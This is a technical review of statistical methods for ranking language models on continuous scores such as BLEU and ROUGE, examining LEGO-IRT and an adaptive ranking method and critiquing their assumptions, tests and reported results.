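When answers are 0 or 1, this is the ordinary likelihood with its sign reversed. Y can also be any fraction, and an exact 0 adds only a finite amount. Takayama and Shimizu used it to combine right-or-wrong answers on MMLU with the probabilities that other models gave to the correct option. It would also work for BLEU, but because it assumes no particular distribution for the scores, the standard errors need a separate calculation.

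### Scores near zero

The logit stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the logit by 0.04, and a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 moves it by 0.70. This matters for BLEU because a good summary can share few word sequences with its reference and score close to zero.

Suppose one language model scores 0.05 on every item, and another scores 0.10 on half of them and 0.01 on the other half. The second has a higher average score (0.055) but a lower average logit (−3.40, against −2.94 for the first), so LEGO-IRT would rank the first model higher if the items had equal discriminations and noise. Ranking models by this kind of ability instead of average BLEU therefore penalizes very low scores more heavily.

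The transformation also complicates predictions, because converting aθ − b back from logits gives the median score rather than the mean. For example, when aθ − b = −3 and σ = 1, the median is 0.047 and the mean is 0.069.

Liao and colleagues define the basic model for scores strictly between 0 and 1 but do not say how they handled scores of exactly 0, which have no finite logit and could be common in BLEU scores of single sentences.

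The value that replaces a zero can matter a great deal. If a language model scores 0.05 on ten items and 0 on an eleventh, its average logit corresponds to a score of 0.035 when 0.001 replaces the zero, and to 0.019 when 0.000001 does. The noise parameter reduces this effect, because an item with both zeros and ordinary scores gets a large σ and therefore little weight, but the replacement value then helps determine how much weight each item gets.

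### Predicting BLEU for seventy models

Liao and colleagues tested 70 language models. The smallest had half a billion parameters, and the strongest included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could to save money, and spent $887 on the commercial models. The models summarized 2,050 news articles from XSUM, a dataset with one-sentence reference summaries, and translated 1,418 texts from the 2020 WMT campaign.

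The paper is inconsistent about the language pair of these translations, but the number of texts suggests that they were probably out of English. In *Findings of the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT20)* (Barrault, Biesialska and colleagues, 2020), the test sets with 1,418 lines were those from English into Czech, German and Chinese. Czech to English had 664 lines and Chinese to English had 2,000.

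In that case the items are paragraphs, because the WMT organizers did not split these English texts into sentences. About 70% of the paragraphs contain only one sentence. The 1,418 paragraphs come from 130 news stories, or about 11 per story. A language model that mistranslates a name or a technical term may repeat the mistake throughout a story, which would violate local independence.

Liao and colleagues first tested how well LEGO-IRT predicts held-out BLEU scores. They fitted it to between 10% and 100% of the training scores and compared it with three simple predictions: the average of all scores, each language model's average, and each item's average. LEGO-IRT had the smallest squared error on both tasks, and its lead was clearest with plenty of data. Across the methods, typical errors were about 0.02 to 0.035 on XSUM and 0.10 to 0.16 on WMT20. The XSUM errors are smaller mainly because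 BLEU varies less there.

None of the three simple predictions uses both the language model and the item. A stronger baseline would add the two effects. For example, if an item averages 0.20 and a language model usually scores 0.03 above the others, this baseline would predict 0.23. LEGO-IRT with equal discriminations applies almost the same rule to logits. The experiment therefore shows that accounting for both ability and difficulty improves predictions, but it doesn't show that the discrimination and noise parameters improve them further.

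### Telling models apart

Liao and colleagues also tested every pair of language models for a difference in ability. They divided the difference between the two estimates by its standard error, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which holds the expected share of false positives among the reported differences to 5%. Their measure, distinguishability, is the share of other models from which a language model differs significantly, averaged over all the models. It was up to 13 percentage points higher with LEGO-IRT than with average logits.

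But Liao and colleagues compared the average logits with a two-sample t-test, which is weaker than necessary because it treats the two models' scores as if they came from unrelated sets of items. Both models took the same items, so subtracting one score from the other on each item would cancel most of the effect of difficulty. Suppose that item difficulty makes logits vary with a standard deviation of 1, and that each score also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 items, the standard error of the difference between two models is 0.16 in the two-sample test and 0.07 in a paired test.

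A paired test doesn't need an item response model, and it might have closed much of the 13-point gap. The test for LEGO-IRT also treats the item parameters as known exactly, although each item's three parameters are estimated from about 70 scores. This makes its differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

### Newcomers and short tests

Liao and colleagues also tested whether item parameters estimated from older models can be used to rank a new one. They set aside five models as newcomers and calibrated the items on the other 65. They then scored each newcomer on random sets of 100 items and compared its rank among all 70 models with its rank on the full data. On XSUM, the average deviation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.20 places with LEGO-IRT and 8.40 with average logits. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of the five, LEGO-IRT did worse, deviating by 5.40 places on average, compared with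 1.95 for average logits.

Liao and colleagues label these numbers absolute deviations, but their algorithm averages signed deviations, so a rank ten places too high cancels a rank ten places too low. The LEGO-IRT result for GPT-4.1 on XSUM confirms this. Its deviations had an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of almost 7, a combination that is impossible for absolute deviations over a few dozen sets.

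The standard deviations are therefore at least as important as the averages. The square root of the sum of their squares gives the typical error of a single test, shown here in places:

| Newcomer | XSUM, average logit | XSUM, LEGO-IRT | WMT20, average logit | WMT20, LEGO-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5 | 7.0 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
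| Qwen3-1.7B | 23.9 | 7.5 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.9 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 6.2 |

LEGO-IRT does better by this measure for all five new models on both tasks, though only slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro on WMT20. Its estimates for Qwen2.5-0.5B on XSUM are off more consistently in one direction, but the errors are still smaller overall.

The large errors for average logits on XSUM are little evidence about the errors for ordinary averages. Few people report an average logit, which a handful of scores near zero can drag down. The algorithm also re-estimates only the new model's average on the 100 items. If those items are hard, its average falls while the other models' averages don't change. Ranking all 70 models on the same 100 items would remove most of this problem without requiring new scores for the older models, since those are already available.

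Liao and colleagues report that 50 items, about 3% of the pool by their count, are enough for a stable estimate. By then, the error in predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's other XSUM scores had stopped falling. The ability estimate could still be imprecise, because the noise in single scores keeps the prediction error from falling to zero even when the ability is known exactly. If σ/a is 1 for every item, the standard error after 50 items is 0.14. If 70 abilities follow a standard normal distribution, neighbors near the middle are only about 0.036 apart, so one standard error spans about four places in the ranking.

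The saving also applies only to new models. Liao and colleagues needed more than 130,000 summaries from the other 65 models to calibrate the XSUM items.

### One general ability and an offset for each metric

The multi-metric version of LEGO-IRT gives language model i an ability for every metric m:

θᵢₘ = ψᵢ + ζᵢₘ

Here ψ (psi) is the model's general ability and ζ (zeta) is its offset on that metric. A summarizer that often reuses the article's wording might have a positive offset for BLEU and a negative one for BERTScore. The general ability has a standard normal prior. The offsets have a joint normal prior centered at zero, and the algorithm estimates their correlations.

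Liao and colleagues used seven metrics: the precision, recall and F1 versions of BERTScore, plus BLEU, ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and METEOR. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and METEOR matches words but also accepts synonyms. LEGO-IRT predicted held-out BLEU scores better with all seven metrics than with BLEU alone. Across their experiments, adding metrics or benchmarks reduced prediction error by up to 10%.

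The improvement is plausible, since an article that is hard to summarize will tend to get low scores on every metric. But the seven scores describe the same output. If a summary misses the point of the article, all seven will probably fall together, yet the model treats them as independent evidence. At worst, if the metrics carry identical information, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

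The formula also gives each item the same a, b and σ on every metric, although Liao and colleagues point out that these can differ. The offsets therefore have to account for the difference in level between the metrics. A BERTScore of 0.88 and a BLEU score of 0.05 may both be unremarkable, yet their logits are almost 5 apart.

This undermines one of the findings. Liao and colleagues use the standard deviation of a model's seven offsets to measure how sensitive it is to the metric. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest values, 1.98 and 1.97, and ranked first and fourth in general ability, which they take as a sign of robustness. But suppose a model scores 0.88 on all three versions of BERTScore, 0.05 on BLEU, 0.25 on METEOR, 0.30 on ROUGE-1 and 0.20 on ROUGE-L. With a = 1, the standard deviation of its logits is already 2.0, because scores on these metrics fall in different parts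 of the scale.

### Where the negative correlations come from

When Liao and colleagues averaged each language model's scores, BLEU and the F1 version of BERTScore correlated at 0.92 across the 70 models, but the offsets for the two metrics correlated at −0.62. The researchers argue that ordinary correlations overstate the agreement between metrics, and that the offsets suggest matching runs of words and matching meaning may work against each other.

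However, removing a common factor tends to produce negative correlations by itself. With two metrics, subtracting each model's average leaves residuals that are exact negatives of each other, so they correlate at −1. The same thing happens in personality tests that make people rank statements. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)*, a study of one such test, notes that when everyone's scores on k scales add up to the same total, the average correlation between the scales is −1/(k − 1), or −0.17 for seven scales.

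The published correlations allow a more direct check. Scaling the seven metrics to equal variance and subtracting each language model's average across them changes the correlation between BLEU and BERTScore F1 from 0.92 to about −0.4, without any item response model. The correlation turns negative because the two metrics agree slightly less with each other than with the set as a whole. If they had correlated at 0.96, it would have stayed positive.

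LEGO-IRT doesn't subtract a plain average, and its general ability is harder to determine. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions stay the same if a constant is added to a language model's general ability and subtracted from all of that model's offsets. The prior pulls the offsets toward zero, which determines the constant.

As in any two-parameter model, doubling every ability and halving every discrimination changes no prediction either. Since the prior fixes the variance of general ability at 1, the extra variance has to go into the offsets, so a smaller share of the total is then "general". The priors largely determine this share, and it can change the sign of the correlation. If two metric abilities have equal variance and correlate at r, and general ability accounts for a share g of that variance, the offsets correlate at

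(r − g) / (1 − g)

With r = 0.92, this gives:

| Share of variance in general ability | Correlation between the offsets |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 92% | 0 |
| 95% | −0.60 |

Psychologists call this kind of design, with one general factor and several narrower ones, a bifactor model. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (Qiao, Chen and Ying, 2024) gives conditions under which data can separate the factors. One condition requires at least two narrower factors on which the items' discriminations are not proportional to their discriminations on the general factor. LEGO-IRT fails this condition because the same discrimination *a* multiplies both ψ and ζ on every metric.

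The differences in level may also contribute. Suppose three language models have BLEU offsets of −3.1, −3.0 and −2.9, and BERTScore offsets of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1. These offsets have a correlation of 1 when measured around their means. But the prior is centered at zero, and their correlation around zero is almost −1 because the BLEU and BERTScore offsets have opposite signs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the offsets for BLEU and METEOR, both low-scoring metrics, correlate at −0.07.

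A real trade-off is still possible. If two summarizers are equally good, the one that paraphrases more may well score higher on BERTScore and lower on BLEU. But the −0.62 would describe only these relative strengths. A language model with a high BLEU score still usually has a high BERTScore, and someone choosing between models needs to know that first.

Brain-imaging researchers have a similar dispute about subtracting the average signal of the whole brain before they correlate regions. *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression*, a review of the practice, reports that the subtraction creates spurious negative correlations in simulations, but that studies of real scans disagree about how many of the negative correlations are spurious. Liao and colleagues could also run a simulation, in which they generate scores from metrics with no trade-off, fit the multi-metric model, and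 see how negative the correlations become.

### Several benchmarks at once

The multi-benchmark version replaces the metric offsets with offsets for each benchmark. Continuous items keep the logit-normal model and right-or-wrong items use the two-parameter logistic model, so one general ability can cover both types of item.

Liao and colleagues did not test a mixture of right-or-wrong and continuous items. They combined three right-or-wrong benchmarks in one experiment, and XSUM with WMT20 in another. In a mixture, the continuous items could dominate the ability estimate. With a = 1 and σ = 0.5, a continuous item provides information of a²/σ², or 4, about ability, while a right-or-wrong item provides at most 0.25. Each translation would then count at least as much as 16 multiple-choice questions, even if BLEU measured the intended ability less well.

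The right-or-wrong benchmarks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. A model fitted to all three together predicted held-out answers better than ordinary item response models and tinyBenchmarks did. In the other experiment, adding XSUM clearly improved the predictions for WMT20.

Average scores on MMLU and C-Eval correlate at 0.78 across the language models, so performance on one largely translates to the other, at least for these models. Liao and colleagues conclude from the offsets, which correlate at 0.00, that performance in one language and task does not directly translate to another. But the zero correlation means only that general ability already accounts for the agreement between the average scores.

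Finally, they compared the general ability from these three benchmarks with scores from LMArena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better response. Forty of the 70 models had these scores.

| Ranking | Kendall's τ with LMArena | Spearman's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average on CommonsenseQA | 0.447 | 0.615 |
| Average on MMLU | 0.633 | 0.809 |
| Average on C-Eval | 0.641 | 0.812 |
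| General ability from LEGO-IRT | 0.651 | 0.836 |

Liao and colleagues cautiously suggest that general ability may agree better with human preferences. But 40 models form 780 pairs, so general ability's lead over C-Eval in Kendall's τ amounts to about four pairs. They also compared general ability only with single benchmarks, not with a plain average of all three. Every item here was multiple-choice, so the result is not evidence for the logit-normal model. They did not compare the abilities estimated with that model with human judgements of the summaries or translations.

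## Adaptive testing that ranks models on continuous scores

LEGO-IRT scores new language models on random items, and Fluid Benchmarking chooses items adaptively but handles only right-or-wrong items. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, by Esma Balkır and colleagues, extends adaptive testing to continuous scores. Their method chooses each model's next item, scores the output with a metric such as ROUGE or COMET, and stops once it can rank the models confidently.

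They posted the paper in January 2026 and later revised it. The results below come from the revision unless stated otherwise. Four of the five authors list Trismik, a University of Cambridge spinout, as an affiliation. According to Cambridge Enterprise's *Helping AI engineers evaluate generative models up to 180x faster*, the company offers an adaptive evaluation platform, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

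### A continuous score with the variance of a right-or-wrong item

A right-or-wrong item with expected score μ has variance μ(1 − μ). Balkır and colleagues keep this formula for continuous scores and multiply it by a constant k:

score ~ N(μ, kμ(1 − μ)), where μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The expected score follows the Rasch curve, so b is still the ability at which the expected score is one half. The noise is largest at that point and shrinks as the expected score nears either end of the scale. All items in a dataset scored with the same metric share one value of k.

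They also write k as 1/a² and call a the discrimination. The average a across their tests is 3.17, so k is about 0.10. With that k, a score has a standard deviation of 0.16 when μ = 0.5 and 0.09 when μ = 0.9.

In this model, every item's curve has the same slope, and a larger a means only that scores lie closer to the curve. In the two-parameter model, a is the steepness of the curve. Balkır and colleagues treat the two uses of a as equivalent because the main part of the information has the same formula, a²μ(1 − μ). But μ changes more slowly with ability when a is not in the curve. With a = 3, both kinds of item provide information of 2.25 when difficulty equals ability. When they differ by one unit, the right-or-wrong item provides 18% of that, and the continuous item provides 79%. Choosing the right item therefore matters much less for continuous scores under this model.

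Scores between 0 and 1 can't be noisier than right-or-wrong answers with the same mean μ, since μ(1 − μ) is the largest variance that mean allows. The paper interprets k above 1 as measurement noisier than right-or-wrong answers, but an estimate above 1 would suggest that the curve predicts the wrong means.

A normal distribution also extends below 0 and above 1. Balkır and colleagues argue that this matters little because the variance shrinks near the ends, but the distance from the mean to the nearer end shrinks faster. With a = 3.17, the share of the distribution above 1 is less than 0.1% when μ = 0.5, 15% when μ = 0.9 and 37% when μ = 0.99. The approximation is good for items near the middle, which an adaptive test mostly uses, and poor for very easy or very hard ones.

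The model needs no special treatment for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which cause problems for beta distributions and logits. Its information formula can also be derived in a few lines.

### Two sources of information

Write v for the variance, and a prime for the slope of a quantity as ability rises. The logarithm of the normal density, leaving out a constant, is

−½ log v − (score − μ)² / (2v)

Its slope with respect to ability has two parts:

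(score − μ)μ′/v + (v′/2v) × [(score − μ)²/v − 1]

Fisher information is the variance of this slope. The first part has variance (μ′)²/v. The second has variance (v′)²/(2v²), because the squared standardized error of a normal variable has a variance of 2. The two parts are uncorrelated because a normal distribution is symmetric, so the information is

I = (μ′)²/v + (v′)²/(2v²)

To apply this to the model, let u = μ(1 − μ). The slope of the logistic curve is μ′ = u. The variance is v = ku, and its slope is v′ = k(1 − 2μ)u. Substituting these gives

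(μ′)²/v = u/k = a²u

(v′)²/(2v²) = (1 − 2μ)²/2 = ½ − 2u

The first term is the information from how high the score is, and the second is the information from how far the score falls from its expected value. Because the spread of scores depends on ability, that distance is also evidence about ability, at least if the assumed variance is right.

Balkır and colleagues use only the first term. To see when this is harmless, add the two:

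I = (a² − 2)u + ½

If a is above √2, or about 1.41, the total rises with u, just as the first term does. Both formulas then put the items in the same order at any given ability estimate. The first item is the one whose difficulty is closest to the estimate, since k is the same for every item. If a is below √2, the full formula reverses this order and puts first the items that the model will almost certainly do very well or very badly on.

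| Expected score μ | a = 3.17, first term | a = 3.17, both terms | a = 1.39, first term | a = 1.39, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

Eight of the nine tests in the paper had a above √2, and rerunning them with the full formula for item selection gave the same items and rankings. The ninth had a = 1.39, where the full information hardly varies and so gives little reason to prefer one item over another. On that test, the full formula made the algorithm choose extreme items, and the average τ with the true ranking fell from 0.67 to 0.38.

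Leaving out the second term also makes the standard errors slightly too large. The effect is tiny for well-matched items, because the term is zero at μ = 0.5. On the eight tests, including the term changed the ability estimates by a median of at most 0.004.

### Estimating difficulty and noise

The difficulty of an item comes from p, its average score across the calibration models:

b = log((1 − p)/p)

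An item with an average score of 0.5 gets b = 0, and one with an average of 0.27 gets b = 1. Balkır and colleagues call this the maximum likelihood estimate when the average ability is zero, but it is exact only if the calibration models are equally able. Suppose half of them have θ = −1 and half have θ = 1, and an item's true difficulty is 1. Their expected scores are 0.12 and 0.50, which average 0.31, so the formula gives b = 0.80. The formula therefore pulls difficulties toward zero but keeps their order.

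The method starts by rescaling the data in two ways. It sets each item's lowest observed score to 0 and its highest to 1, which changes what ability and difficulty mean. It also stretches the item averages to cover nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. If the averages originally run from 0.30 to 0.50, an average of 0.42 becomes 0.60, and the item's difficulty changes from 0.32 to −0.41.

The noise parameter compares the actual errors with the largest variances possible:

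k = Σ(score − μ)² / Σμ(1 − μ)

The sums run over all calibration models and items. If there were only two scores, 0.6 and 0.7, with predictions of 0.5 and 0.8, k would be 0.02/0.41, or 0.049, which corresponds to a = 4.5. Every deviation from the curve adds to k, including those that arise because a model is particularly strong on some kinds of item.

Because all items share one k, chance overestimates of an item's discrimination can't distort item selection. But it also means the method can't favor items that do separate models well, and Balkır and colleagues list item-specific discriminations as future work.

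They do discard items whose scores correlate negatively with the abilities of the calibration models, meaning that weaker models tend to score higher on them. This filter is rough because each calibration set has only 17 models. With a sample that small, an item with a true correlation of 0.2 would have about a 22% chance of being discarded, and an item unrelated to ability would be kept half the time.

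### The ranking loop

If one language model is far ahead of the others, a rough estimate of its ability is enough to put it first. Balkır and colleagues therefore stop according to how certain the ranking is, not how small each standard error is:

1. Start every model's ability at the median item difficulty, with a prior standard deviation of 5, and give each model a few informative items.
2. Rank the models by estimated ability and compute the confidence in the order of each neighboring pair.
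3. Stop if every neighboring pair is settled or the budget has run out.
4. Otherwise, choose a model from one of the unsettled pairs, taking cost and uncertainty into account.
5. Give it the unused item with the most information, update its ability, and return to step 2.

The confidence that model i is better than model j is

P(θᵢ > θⱼ) = Φ((θᵢ − θⱼ) / √(SEᵢ² + SEⱼ²))

where the two abilities are estimates and SE is the standard error of each. Suppose two models have each taken 20 items with expected scores near 0.5, and a = 3.17. Each item provides information of 3.17² × 0.25, or 2.51. Twenty provide 50.2, so each standard error is 1/√50.2, or 0.14. The standard error of the difference is 0.20. If the estimated abilities are 0.3 apart, the confidence is Φ(1.5), or 93%.

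That is below the 95% level used in the experiments, so the pair is still unsettled. If the budget runs out at this point, the method reports a tie, which means only that the evidence is insufficient. The data still favor one model by a wide margin.

The text and the pseudocode give different stopping thresholds. In the text, a 95% level is two-sided, so the confidence must exceed 97.5% or fall below 2.5%, while the pseudocode uses 95% and 5%. If the gap of 0.3 persisted, testing of the pair would stop after about 24 items per model under the pseudocode's rule and 34 under the text's. For a single check, the text's rule would mistakenly separate two equally good models 5% of the time, compared with 10% for the pseudocode's.

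Under either rule, close pairs of models need many more items. A gap of 0.1 needs nine times as many as a gap of 0.3, or roughly 220 to 310 per model.

Step 4 picks the model with the highest value of

SE² / ((n + 1)c)

where n is the number of items the model has taken and c is its cost per item. Testing either model in a pair makes their difference more certain, so it makes sense to test the cheaper one more often. As n grows, SE² falls in proportion to 1/n, so the value falls roughly as 1/(n²c). If one model costs four times as much per item as the other, the rule ends up giving the cheaper one about twice as many items. This is also the most efficient split in the standard theory of sampling with unequal costs. The gain is modest, though. For the same money as 20 items each, it reduces the variance of the difference by 10%.

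### The risk of checking after every item

Balkır and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence level applies to one pair of models at a time. They calculate that if five models are equally good and each of the four neighboring pairs has a 5% error rate, the ranking has about an 18% chance of falsely separating at least one pair. With 20 models, the same calculation gives 62%. Correcting for multiple comparisons would reduce this risk, but it would require more items and might use up much of the saving in items.

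Repeated checking is a separate problem. The loop recomputes its confidence after every item and stops when the result looks decisive. Each check is another chance for a random fluctuation to push the confidence past the threshold and end the test.

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 items. They ranked the models with standard tests designed to have a 5% error rate when the results are checked once. With one check, the tests produced at least one false statement in 3% to 4% of runs. With 200 checks, this rose to 30% with one test and 51% with another. Their own method, which stays valid however often someone checks, was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

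This is probably less of a problem for the adaptive ranker in practice. Each model answers at least 10 items before testing can stop, and the experiments allowed about 20 per model, so there were few extra looks at the results. A larger budwould allow more looks and so increase the risk. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on shortening benchmarks, concludes that reliable early stopping requires a statistical rule designed for sequential data.

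No such rule fits this ranker yet. Khosravi and Huo require a random item order, which rules out adaptive selection. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) allows adaptive sampling, but it uses preferences between two models' responses rather than a separate score for each output.

### Twenty-one models and nine tests

Balkır and colleagues tested 21 models from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Qwen. Most were smaller models such as GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model processed every item at four temperature settings, which control how random the output is.

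| Dataset | Task | Items | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLaySumm | Summarize biomedical articles for the public | 1,376 | ROUGE-L, BERTScore, FKGL |
| GovReport | Summarize US government reports | 973 | ROUGE-L |
| TruthfulQA | Answer questions that invite common misconceptions | 817 | LLM judge, BERTScore |
| FLORES | Translate from Turkish to English | 1,012 | BLEU, COMET |
| Nemotron-PII | Find personal information in documents | 2,000 | F1-based score |

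FKGL, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, uses sentence and word lengths to estimate how many years of schooling a text requires. Unlike the other scores, it measures a summary's readability, not its correctness. The LLM judge, GPT-4.1-nano, was given lists of correct and incorrect answers and graded on a ten-point rubric. The BERTScore for TruthfulQA is the response's similarity to the closest correct answer minus its similarity to the closest incorrect one, rescaled so that 0.5 means equally similar to both.

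In each of five rounds, the researchers set aside four models and calibrated the items on the other 17. The four temperatures gave 68 sets of scores, but these aren't independent respondents, because a model tends to score low on the same items at every temperature. The GPT-5 models have no temperature setting, so their four sets came from identical settings.

The adaptive ranker then tested the four new models at temperature 0. Scores for every item already existed, so the ranker looked them up. The researchers treated the ranking based on the full dataset as correct and repeated each round with 20 random seeds.

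### A small lead over a fixed set of items

The adaptive ranker averaged a Kendall's τ of 0.75 across the nine tests with about 2% of the data, or around 20 items per model. Randomly chosen items averaged 0.62. A fixed subset of informative items averaged 0.71 and beat the adaptive ranker on four of the tests.

The evidence that adaptive selection is better than a fixed subset is weak. Four models form six pairs to put in order, and the averages correspond to 5.25 correct pairs for the adaptive ranker, 5.13 for the fixed subset and 4.86 for random items. Adapting the test to each model gains about an eighth of a pair over a good fixed subset. The nine tests also use the same 21 models in the same five groups, and τ varies widely from group to group.

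The difference may be so small because the four models have similar abilities. Under the IRT model, if their abilities lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an item with difficulty b = 0 provides at least 94% as much information about each of them as a perfectly matched item would. A fixed set of items of middling difficulty is then nearly ideal for all four. Adaptive selection should help more when the models differ greatly, as they do at different stages of training.

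The random baseline also draws separate items for each model, so one model may get easier ones. Using the same random items for all four models would probably have made a stronger baseline. The fixed subset, which uses the same items for every model, accounts for about two thirds of the adaptive ranker's lead over random items.

Adaptive item selection has its largest advantage over random selection when tests are short. When Balkır and colleagues turned off the stopping rule and let the tests run longer, the gap between the two shrank on most datasets.

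The first version of the paper also measured what the stopping rule saves by comparing the ranker with a fixed-length adaptive test. The fixed-length test gave all four models as many items as the ranker had used for its most heavily tested model. Average τ was 0.73 for both, but the ranker used 32% fewer items and cost 42% less. Some saving was certain, since no model could take more items under the ranker than in the fixed-length test, but the extra items did not improve the average. Each method did better on some individual tests. On FLORES with COMET, for example, the fixed-length test reached 0.80 and the ranker only 0.68.

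### Half of the pairs end as ties

When the ranker put one model above another with enough confidence, it was right 99% of the time. But it called 51% of pairs ties, while only 26% were ties in the full data, where a tie means that resampling the items left the order uncertain. The ranker therefore failed to order at least a third of the pairs that really differed. The 99% covers only the 49% of pairs it did order, which are presumably the easier ones.

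This much caution is expected with such short tests. After 20 items per model at a = 3.17, the ranker needs an ability gap of 0.33 to 0.39, depending on the threshold, to rank one model above the other. Near the middle of the scale, that gap corresponds to a difference of 0.08 to 0.10 in the expected rescaled score.

For many purposes, a result of "undecided" is more useful than a forced ranking. If the ranker can't separate two models, someone choosing between them could take the cheaper one. But someone who needs to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last would have to test both on more items.

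The ranker was appropriately cautious on TruthfulQA with BERTScore, where all the models scored within 0.7 percentage points of one another. In the first version, it called every pair a tie, and 73% of pairs were ties in the full data. On Nemotron-PII, it called 65% of pairs ties when only 7% were.

The first version's confident orderings were right only 95% of the time, and its worst errors were missed ties. On TruthfulQA with the LLM judge, three of the models in one group were tied, but the ranker kept placing one below the other two. It recognized these ties in only 1 to 3 of 20 runs. On GovReport, it missed one tie in all 20 runs.

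Adaptive selection may cause this repeated mistake, which random noise would not produce. It keeps choosing the same items of middling difficulty, and a model may be unusually weak on just those items. Testing more of them shrinks the standard error without removing the bias. Consistent with this, the share of true GovReport ties that the ranker detected fell steadily as the test budget grew. Mixing in some random items might help. It would also make it harder for developers to train for the items most likely to appear, a risk that Balkır and colleagues mention.

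Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive tests also make individual results harder to compare, because two models may have answered different items. They recommend keeping a complete log of each test.

### The variance assumption often fails

Balkır and colleagues checked the assumed variance kμ(1 − μ) by grouping the data by predicted score, measuring the variance in each group, and comparing it with the formula. They measured fit with R², which is 1 if the formula predicts the variances perfectly, 0 if it does only as well as assuming the average variance for every group, and negative if it does worse.

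| Dataset and score | Discrimination a | R² of the variance | Average τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLaySumm, ROUGE-L | 4.13 | −8.2 | 0.96 |
| BioLaySumm, BERTScore | 3.40 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| GovReport, ROUGE-L | 4.79 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| BioLaySumm, FKGL | 2.34 | −666 | 0.78 |
| FLORES, BLEU | 3.12 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Nemotron-PII, F1-based | 1.36 | −20.5 | 0.67 |
| FLORES, COMET | 4.07 | −20.3 | 0.67 |
| TruthfulQA, LLM judge | 2.59 | −1.2 | 0.64 |
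| TruthfulQA, BERTScore | 2.65 | −1,524 | 0.52 |

The formula fits better than a constant variance on only three of the nine tests, and its fit on those three is modest. An R² of −1,524 means its squared errors are 1,525 times those of a constant. But R² exaggerates the failure when the true variance hardly changes from group to group, because a constant then fits almost perfectly.

A worse variance fit doesn't make the rankings proportionally worse. BioLaySumm with ROUGE-L has the best rankings although its variance doesn't fit at all, probably because the variance formula has little influence on the order of the models. Item selection depends only on how close an item's difficulty b is to the ability estimate. The selected items therefore have expected scores near 0.5, where the formula gives them nearly the same variance and hence nearly equal weight, so a wrong variance would barely change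 the ability estimates.

Misfit can make the standard errors wrong. Suppose scores near the middle of the scale have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the formula gives 0.16 because it averages over the whole scale. The true standard error after 20 items is then 0.18 instead of 0.14, and a stated confidence of 95% should be only about 90%. Misfit would therefore affect ties and stopping decisions first, which τ does not measure. The 99% accuracy of the confident orderings suggests that such errors were not a serious problem on these datasets as a whole.

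Balkır and colleagues consider low discrimination a bigger problem than poor fit. With discrimination a = 1.39, the best possible Nemotron-PII item provides information of 0.48, so it takes about five such items to match one at a = 3.17. In the first version, randomly chosen items did slightly better than adaptively chosen ones on this dataset (0.71 against 0.67).

Discrimination is not a dependable guide to ranking quality either. The first version reported a correlation of 0.68 between a and τ across the nine tests. The revised values in the table give about 0.48, which is weak evidence from nine points. COMET has one of the highest discriminations but one of the lower τ values, and the two TruthfulQA tests have the lowest τ values even though their discrimination is almost twice that of Nemotron-PII. Ranking quality depends on how large the noise is relative to the gaps between the models,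 which a does not measure.

The revised paper therefore presents the method as a way to recover the ranking that a full benchmark would give, not to measure ability in the psychometric sense. For that purpose, a wrong variance is tolerable as long as the ranking is correct. θ is then mainly a substitute for the average rescaled score on one dataset, so if the scores are BLEU scores, the method still ranks models by BLEU.

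### Models from unseen families

In the main experiment, a new model could be closely related to models in the calibration set. For example, GPT-4.1-mini might be new while GPT-4.1-nano was in the set. Models from the same company may score poorly on the same items, which would make the item difficulties look more general than they are.

Balkır and colleagues' best evidence for adapting the test to each model comes from testing models whose families were absent from calibration. Average τ was 0.76 for the adaptive ranker, 0.58 for random items and 0.63 for the fixed subset. The adaptive ranker did about as well as it had on familiar families, while the fixed subset lost nearly half of its lead over random items.

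However, the test is small. In the first version, the researchers calibrated on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and ranked only three others: Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They reported a τ of 0.84 for adaptive items and 0.68 for random ones, but three models form only three pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by 0.67. Repeating the test with different random seeds shows how stable the ranking of these three models is, but doesn't test the method on more models.

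Models stronger than those used for calibration are a harder case than models from a new family. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compares 11 methods for predicting benchmark results from a few items, across 19 benchmarks. All of them depended on similarity between new and old models, and their accuracy dropped markedly on models stronger than the calibration models. The three new models in the family test were not clearly stronger than the calibration models, so that test does not address this problem. Today's strongest models are far more capable than any of the 21 and might score near the top on most items, in which case the item difficulties would need recalibrating.

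### About seventy evaluations to break even

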